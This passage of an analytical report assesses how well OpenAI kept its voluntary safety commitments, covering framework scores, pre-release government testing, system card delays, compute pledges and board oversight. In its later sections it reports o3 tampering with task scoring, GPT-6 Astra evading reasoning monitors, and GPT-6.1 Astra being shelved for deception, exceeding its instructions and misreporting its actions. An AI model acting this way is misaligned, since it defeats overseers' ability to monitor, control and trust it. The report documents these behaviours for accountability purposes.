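| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
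| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 51% |

The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company has reached. Even a company that adopted every good idea in the industry would score only 51%. But that figure also means that OpenAI could improve its framework a good deal, especially in governance, by adopting what other companies already do.

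OpenAI's governance marks vary widely. It got 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees safety decisions. It got 50% for the advisory group's ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. It got 0% for internal audit. It got 25% for whistleblowing because the framework includes a whistleblower policy but doesn't promise to protect people who use the policy from retaliation.

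OpenAI's thresholds define severe harm in deaths and dollars, but they do not specify how probable such harm would have to be for the company to consider the risk unacceptable. OpenAI got 50% for its promise to halt development at the Critical level, tied for the highest score of the twelve. It lost marks because the framework does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.

The study's section on weakened commitments covers only xAI and Google DeepMind, which revised their frameworks while the research was under way. Elsewhere, the researchers mention that OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, and that the 2025 version has no comparable process. OpenAI had acknowledged in the 2023 framework that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete, and losing this process is a step backwards for a framework meant to cover dangers that nobody has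 seen yet. Like every other company in the study, OpenAI scored 10% or less for identifying unknown risks.

These scores depend on whether a rule exists and how firmly and fully the company has written it down, not on whether the rule is good. A company could therefore score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. This does not affect OpenAI's score, but several of G42's marks are the highest in the study, so they raise the top scores among OpenAI's peers.

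The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them in six areas. OpenAI came second overall with a C, behind Anthropic with a C+. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, in winter 2025. The lower grade may exaggerate a small decline, since OpenAI scored 2.28 and 2.3 earns a C+.

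OpenAI got a C+ in the safety frameworks category alone, between Anthropic's B- and Google DeepMind's C. The panel objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute urged the company to make its thresholds measurable and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the panel's finding that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from promises to pause. The charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, because Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. The panel's specific complaint about OpenAI concerned the clause that lets it adjust safeguards in response to rivals' releases, which is different from abandoning a promise to pause.

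The C+ and SaferAI's 33% are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for this part of the index, although the institute's own panel did the grading. For OpenAI, that evidence came from the April 2025 framework. OpenAI published its separate document for California and the EU six days before the institute stopped collecting material, probably too late to affect the grade.

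The panel's grades are also hard to check because each expert could weigh the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, though a company could do neither and still be careful.

The index has one entry specifically about Seoul. Two years after the summit, it lists OpenAI's framework as published, with implementation "in progress", while Anthropic's and Meta's are "substantially implemented". The comparison looks unfavorable to OpenAI, though the gap may partly reflect how generously each company describes itself, since Anthropic's status comes from its own answer to the survey.

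### Why OpenAI scored both 83% and 33%

Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence that OpenAI had taken a particular step, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how firmly and completely OpenAI's framework commits it to such steps in future. A company that takes many sensible steps without promising to continue them will score well on the first measure and badly on the second.

For example, reviewers scored OpenAI differently on sharing information with governments. Wang and colleagues gave it the full point because it had signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. SaferAI gave it only 10% because OpenAI's framework mentions working with governments and industry bodies without specifying what it would tell them. Both marks are reasonable, since OpenAI had an agreement but its framework didn't require it to keep one.

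On outside testing, OpenAI got a full point for having used external red-teamers but only 25% on whether third parties can repeat its evaluations, because the framework lets the company decide that.

The scoring scales widen the gap, because evidence that is just good enough earns full marks on a yes-or-no indicator, while SaferAI gave 25% to a criterion that a company had partially addressed. Wang and colleagues could use blog posts, research papers and system cards, whereas SaferAI read only the frameworks. SaferAI had included other documents in an earlier edition but dropped them, partly because a research paper or a report on one model may describe something a company did only once.

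Neither figure measures compliance with the Seoul commitments. The 83% leaves out thresholds, and the 33% includes many things the commitments never required, such as internal audits and a dedicated risk officer. SaferAI's study is still more useful for judging OpenAI's framework, because it covers the rules that are supposed to apply when a model becomes dangerous.

Wang and colleagues relied on OpenAI's own account of its past actions, and SaferAI relied on the company's stated plans. Neither group observed what OpenAI did. A company could break a firmly worded rule and still keep its score for writing it. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a report on the model's tests.

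The Future of Life Institute's panel considered lawsuits, press reports and other evidence of conduct. But it averaged the grades for all six areas, so even a serious breach in one area might lower OpenAI's overall grade only modestly.

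## What OpenAI did: releases, testing access and resources

OpenAI reported on its own conduct in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report for the Paris summit of February 2025. It said it had published system cards for six products since signing the White House commitments, and that the US and UK AI safety institutes had tested two of its models. It had released four reports on how it disrupted misuse by propagandists and state-backed hackers. It labelled every DALL-E 3 image and Sora video with data recording the file's origin. OpenAI's board had a new Safety and Security Committee that could delay a release.

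Outsiders can confirm much of this because the system cards and misuse reports are public. But OpenAI dated most of the cards without dating the releases they described, so its account doesn't show how late one card was. It also left out the 20% compute promise and the Deployment Safety Board, two of the easiest items to check in its Bletchley submission.

### Access for government testers

At Bletchley the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. Press coverage named OpenAI among the companies that had agreed to deepen the access they already gave the UK's AI taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. Nobody seems to have published the terms. The summit's public documents contain no promise by a named company to submit its future models, so OpenAI may have agreed to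 submit every major model for testing or only to cooperate more generally.

In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three in its newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and wrote that only Google DeepMind had given access. When a reporter for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* raised the problem with the UK government in May, a spokesperson said that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not address the missing access.

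The charge rests on press reporting. It is weaker against OpenAI than against Anthropic, which in March had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public. OpenAI's main language model release between the summit and the Politico report was GPT-4 Turbo, announced four days after the summit closed. The institute could hardly have tested it in that time. OpenAI replied in the Paris report by pointing to its later agreements, without mentioning the dispute.

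The most important of these came on 29 August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI would give it access to major new models before and after their release. The US institute works with its UK counterpart on the tests. The agreement is also voluntary, but it has written terms, which Bletchley lacked. The two institutes tested o1-preview and o1, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, and published a joint report on o1 in December. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the older models. The report is some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour because it comes from the testers. There is no public sign that either institute tested GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in May.

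Access continued in 2025. OpenAI reported in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models that both institutes had early versions. The US institute tested the models' cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute also tested chemical capabilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do unaided, examined the models over 15 days and caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR warned that testing a fully trained model allows only limited assurances about its safety.

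By September 2025 the companies' reputations had partly reversed. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with testing bodies, while civil society groups worried about Google DeepMind. In November 2026 OpenAI went further with private assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR and three other research organisations work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

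### Reports with releases

Under the sixth White House commitment, companies agreed to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". The commitment sets no deadline, but a report is much more useful to outsiders if it comes out at the same time as the model.

| Model or product | First release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
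| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | None |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

GPT-4o is the worst case among the models that eventually got a system card. At launch, OpenAI wrote only that the model scored no higher than medium in any category of its Preparedness Framework. In that framework, OpenAI had promised a frequently updated public scorecard with a rating for each category, before and after safeguards. Archived copies of the launch page show that OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" section between 24 and 26 July, but it gave only an overall rating of medium. OpenAI didn't provide the breakdown until it published the system card in August.

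The length of the tests is harder to establish. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes the Post's source inside the company, who said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe and that "we basically failed at the process." OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

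Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI marked the July scorecard as updated on 8 May, five days before the launch. If that is when it settled the rating, the company finished the assessment in time, as its framework required, but left itself very little time to act on a bad result. A short final test is less worrying if testers have already examined a similar version of the model, as the outside experts OpenAI brought in may have done. Anyone can verify the 87-day delay, but the report of a one-week test depends on anonymous insiders.

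OpenAI handled deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, somewhat better. It launched the tool to subscribers paying $200 a month and promised in the Paris report to publish a system card before expanding access. It kept that promise, publishing the card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans, but the $200 subscribers had already used the tool for three weeks. In effect, OpenAI did not treat the first launch as a public release.

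OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so did not need one. A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some safety results for the model on a new web page. This defence fits the wording of OpenAI's promises fairly well. OpenAI's own reasoning models were already stronger than GPT-4.1 at many tasks, so the White House commitment probably did not cover it. OpenAI released o3, with a full card, two days after GPT-4.1. But OpenAI had earlier gone beyond the text of its promises by publishing cards for products that were not new frontier models, such as GPT-4's ability to read images, and it did not keep to that standard with GPT-4.1.

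OpenAI's record in 2026 looks better. It released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated Critical, together with a system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. Astra sometimes evaded this monitoring when testers told it to.

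The favourable findings are more open to dispute. OpenAI called Astra better aligned, meaning more inclined to behave as its developers intend, partly because it drew about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, objected that such counts come from mundane tasks and cannot support broad claims about alignment. The reviewer could raise this objection only because OpenAI had published the evidence.

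### The 20% compute promise

OpenAI first made the 20% promise in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team, and gave itself four years to use the compute. The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, its co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

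Leike ran the team and complained under his own name, so there is little reason to doubt the shortage. But he gave no figures, and the more specific claim comes from anonymous sources.

OpenAI responded in a letter to US senators that summer, saying that the commitment had always covered "safety efforts happening across our company" over several years and that the company was still upholding it. OpenAI disputed who was supposed to get the compute, but did not deny that the Superalignment team got less than a fifth.

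The original announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. However, it reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety work in general. In its Bletchley submission, OpenAI also told the UK government that the compute would go to the Superalignment team. If OpenAI always meant the compute for the whole company, it described the plan badly to a government that had asked for a careful account.

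OpenAI has probably kept the promise by now, on its own broad reading of it. Its total compute has grown enormously since 2023, and safety systems use a good deal of it. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' behaviour used roughly 20% as much compute as running those models. Use on that scale could easily exceed a fifth of the compute the company owned in mid-2023. On the narrower reading, the compute must go towards aligning superintelligence. OpenAI has until July 2027 to do that, and it has published no figures that would let anyone check its progress.

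### The Deployment Safety Board

In June 2024 the New York Times published a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the two companies' joint board. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Microsoft initially denied that the tests had involved GPT-4. After publication, it admitted that Bing had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

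The allegation was second-hand, but Microsoft's concession makes it well supported. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed review from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. OpenAI defended its safety record to the Times in general terms.

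The tests undermine the Bletchley submission's account of the board, though they did not break a promise made there because they took place a year earlier, in 2022. OpenAI presented the board as a working safeguard and named GPT-4 as the first model it had reviewed, but did not tell the UK that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on users before any review. There is no public record of the board's decisions since then. OpenAI's Paris report credits the Safety Advisory Group and the directors' new committee with overseeing releases, which suggests they have replaced the joint board in practice.

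### Reporting flaws

*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* tested a different promise by examining how companies received reports of security flaws and unsafe model behaviour in February 2024. The researcher acted as an ordinary member of the public and sent trial reports to see whether the procedures worked. OpenAI scored 12 out of 20, slightly above the average of 11. It tied with Cohere for eighth place among sixteen companies, behind Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta.

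The standard was low, since a company could have scored 17 just by listing an email address and replying to messages. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes. Companies generally did worse on flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, than on conventional security holes, for which the software industry has had reporting channels for decades.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the test. In its Paris report, it instead cites its bounty scheme for security flaws and public contests in which people try to jailbreak its models. These are relevant to the White House commitment, which calls for rewards, but the test did not score rewards. The UK, however, had asked for a clear public process that functions effectively, and a trial report is better evidence of that than a company's description. But the result is almost three years old and covers one person's attempts at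 a single moment. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) still found security processes around AI "fragmented and underexplored", though that describes the industry and not OpenAI in particular.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised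 scope and whether it reported what it had done.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a loss for OpenAI, which had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But an unsupervised agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety reason.

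Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed its thresholds. That rule could plausibly have led to this decision. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it wrote that its safeguards had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking, a greater tendency to exceed its authority would have weakened the protection against unauthorised actions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could not then have released the model until it fixed the problem.

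But OpenAI did not publicly justify the decision that way. Jain spoke of a bar for alignment, and the framework has no threshold for deception. Altman was similarly vague in August, when OpenAI paused some training. He wrote in a post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 lists loss of control as a risk, including a model that evades its developer's controls, but the company did not cite that document either.

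The shelving therefore looks more like OpenAI applying a separate company standard than following paragraph IV. The August slowdown is a better example of the Seoul rule because OpenAI tied it to the Critical threshold, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

A separate standard can still be good, and this one stopped a release that the published thresholds might have allowed. But OpenAI can change it without telling anyone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, gives results for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and covers respect for warnings and deceptive interactions with users. By mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the line. Outsiders can compare the published results, but without a public pass mark they cannot tell whether the later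 models met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.
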